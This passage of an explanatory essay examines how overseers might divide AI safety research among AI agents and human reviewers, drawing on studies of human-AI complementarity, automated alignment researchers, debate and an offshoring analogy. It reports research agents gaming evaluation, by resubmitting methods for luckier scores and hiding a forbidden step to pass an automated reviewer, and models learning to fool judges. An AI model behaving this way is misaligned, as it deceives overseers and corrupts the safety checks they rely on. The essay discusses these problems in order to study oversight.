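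Stability limits how much uncertain subclaims can affect the conclusion, but it doesn't make the subclaims more certain. If ρ is 4 and each subclaim has a 20% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can have up to an 80% chance of being wrong. Research on whether an AI system is safe may consist largely of such uncertain subclaims.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. The research has to produce one estimate of the chance that the new agents are secretly pursuing goals of their own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research do not sabotage it.

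They worry most about what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Dividing one of these tasks can produce a subtask of the same kind, such as deciding how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to another model.

Combining the answers is another such task. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe. Suppose each has a one in five chance of being wrong, and any one correct paper would be enough to show safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a one in five chance of being false, the risk is 20%. Reviewers who each read one paper could all judge it correctly without knowing which figure applies. Relying on a few key papers would simplify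 the calculation, but the overseer would have to trust whoever chose them.

Human research has the same weaknesses, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to make them harder to spot. Training on human approval tends to leave the errors people don't notice. AI systems also make mistakes a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a falsely reassuring safety estimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

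An AI system could also do harm through several pieces of work that each look harmless.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to improve divided oversight. One is to have an agent produce a small number of new studies that capture the lessons of a much larger body of research. A second agent would then try to predict the conclusions of the larger body from the small set alone. The accuracy of its predictions would show how much context the small set had kept, and people would have fewer papers to combine.

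### Sending the doubtful pieces to people

Another way to divide the work is to let an AI model do most of it and send people only the pieces the model is unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using 1,886 questions about facts, specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence. Three to five people also answered each question, from a group of more than 420 recruited online.

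On the 952 questions in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Using the people's answer when the model's confidence was low raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance. The model was wrong and the people right on just 8.9% of questions, so even always choosing correctly between them would have reached only about 78%. The model's confidence was a poor indicator of where it needed help, and on the deception questions it was no indicator at all.

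Xu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on the questions with the lowest confidence. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But the improvement came mainly on questions the model had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could have been chance. The help mostly led people to agree with the model, so it is little use to an overseer who wants them to catch the model's errors.

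In the other, the model split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. It flagged about a fifth of them for people because its confidence was below 80%, then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long passages, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on facts people could look up. It fell by 42 points on graduate-level science and did not change on deception. These figures come from only 122 questions, so some of them could easily be due to chance.

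The failure on deception came from how the model divided the task, which was to judge whether an AI in a conversation was acting suspiciously. When the conversation was about gardening, the model produced subtasks about gardening advice. None of them covered the AI's behaviour, so people never got to judge it. Being able to see the full list of subtasks didn't make up for the omission.

Specialists might have done much better than these volunteers, and the study used only one small model. On one set of deception questions, though, people were better than the model at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, but worse at noticing technical threats. Neither the confidence scores nor the subtasks gave an overseer a good way to use that difference.

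### Research with a scoreboard

AI agents do very well when someone has already decided what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. An earlier Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), found that agents could outperform human researchers on one well-specified problem.

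Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five tests. According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, their methods closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their methods. Even so, starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

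The agents needed little continuous context. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a file of what that agent had tried before and a forum where all five agents posted their methods and results. But people had already supplied a lot of context by choosing the failures, the tests and the rules.

The scoring rule was also strict. It took the geometric mean of the improvements on the separate tests, so a method that failed to improve on one test scored zero overall. When the researchers had agents improve on a single test, the results didn't carry over to others, which is a warning for overseers who plan to rely on one narrow check.

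A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and some hid a forbidden step so that the automated reviewer would approve their code. The rate was low under close monitoring, but these cases show that an agent under review may tailor what it writes to get the reviewer's approval.

Chen and colleagues chose these tasks partly because of the argument by Bowkis and colleagues. In these tasks, fixed tests show whether a method works, so less depends on human judgement. No such tests exist for deciding which research matters, and Baig and colleagues found that the best model agreed with researchers on that question only 60% of the time. Success on the ten failures is therefore good evidence that overseers can delegate well-measured research, but weak evidence that they can delegate the choice of what to measure.

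### How far the offshoring comparison holds

Some of the problems with offshoring came from dividing the work, and others came from the people, distances and contracts involved. Only the problems caused by dividing the work should apply fully to AI reviewers.

| What happened in offshoring | With AI reviewers |
|---|---|
| Lucent's teams made conflicting assumptions without noticing | Carries over, and Xia and colleagues saw it happen with coding agents |
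| The carmaker's engineers left out what a model was for | Carries over, since an AI also needs to be told the purpose |
| Engineers in India lacked everyday knowledge of cars | Mostly doesn't carry over, because models have wide general knowledge |
| Coordinators hid how much work had come back wrong | Carries over if an AI assistant manages the reviewers |
| Firms underestimated the cost of managing links between tasks | Probably carries over, though each question costs less |
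| Developers waited days for answers from other sites | Mostly doesn't carry over |
| A supplier's trained staff left the bank's projects | Doesn't carry over if the overseer saves what the model has learned |
| The bank's suppliers rarely exploited it | An overseer can't count on this |

An overseer can easily give each AI reviewer the whole file, which was never true of a supplier's workers. This weakens the original reason for isolating reviewers. A current model can read the hospital's forty pages and the contracts behind them in minutes. Reading everything may make it less careful with each part, but the director can have some copies read one part and others the whole. The main reason left for dividing work of this size is that the director can't simply trust one model's result.

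An overseer can also question a saved copy of a model, which no client could do with an engineer. Barnes and Christiano proposed saving a copy of an AI debater whenever it makes a statement, so that its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has all the context of that moment but doesn't know how the debate went on, so it can't adjust its answer to fit what came later. In their trials with people, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point stood in for the copy.

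The director could do this with the AI system that wrote the hospital report, using one copy saved just after the price comparison and another saved just after the storage plan. If the director asks both copies how often the lorries come, one will probably say monthly and the other weekly. Somebody still has to think of the question, but unlike the carmaker's engineers, the director doesn't have to guess in advance what a reviewer will need to know.

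Copying also makes shared errors more likely. If the copy that wrote the price page overlooked delivery costs, the copy that reviews it may overlook them too. Offshoring firms seldom had to worry about this, so the tests of panels of AI judges are a better guide to the problem than the firms' experience.

The bank's experience with its suppliers is the most misleading comparison. Dibbern and colleagues found that suppliers' staff mostly tried hard and misunderstood, so better explanations would have solved much of the problem. But training a model on reviewers' verdicts is close to selecting from millions of variants according to how well their work gets past inspectors, and nobody had selected the bank's programmers that way. In Brown-Cohen and Kenton's experiments, the model learned to fool the judge even though it wasn't short of context. Giving reviewers more context would help with misunderstandings,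 but an overseer would also need some defence against work shaped to pass review.

An overseer of advanced AI may also be reviewing work that only the AI fully understands. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic found that access alone doesn't solve this problem. In offshoring, the client held most of the missing context and had to pass it on to the supplier. At the carmaker and the bank, the client usually knew more than the supplier and could recognise a bad result on sight. The overseer of an advanced AI may instead have to get the missing context from the system under review.
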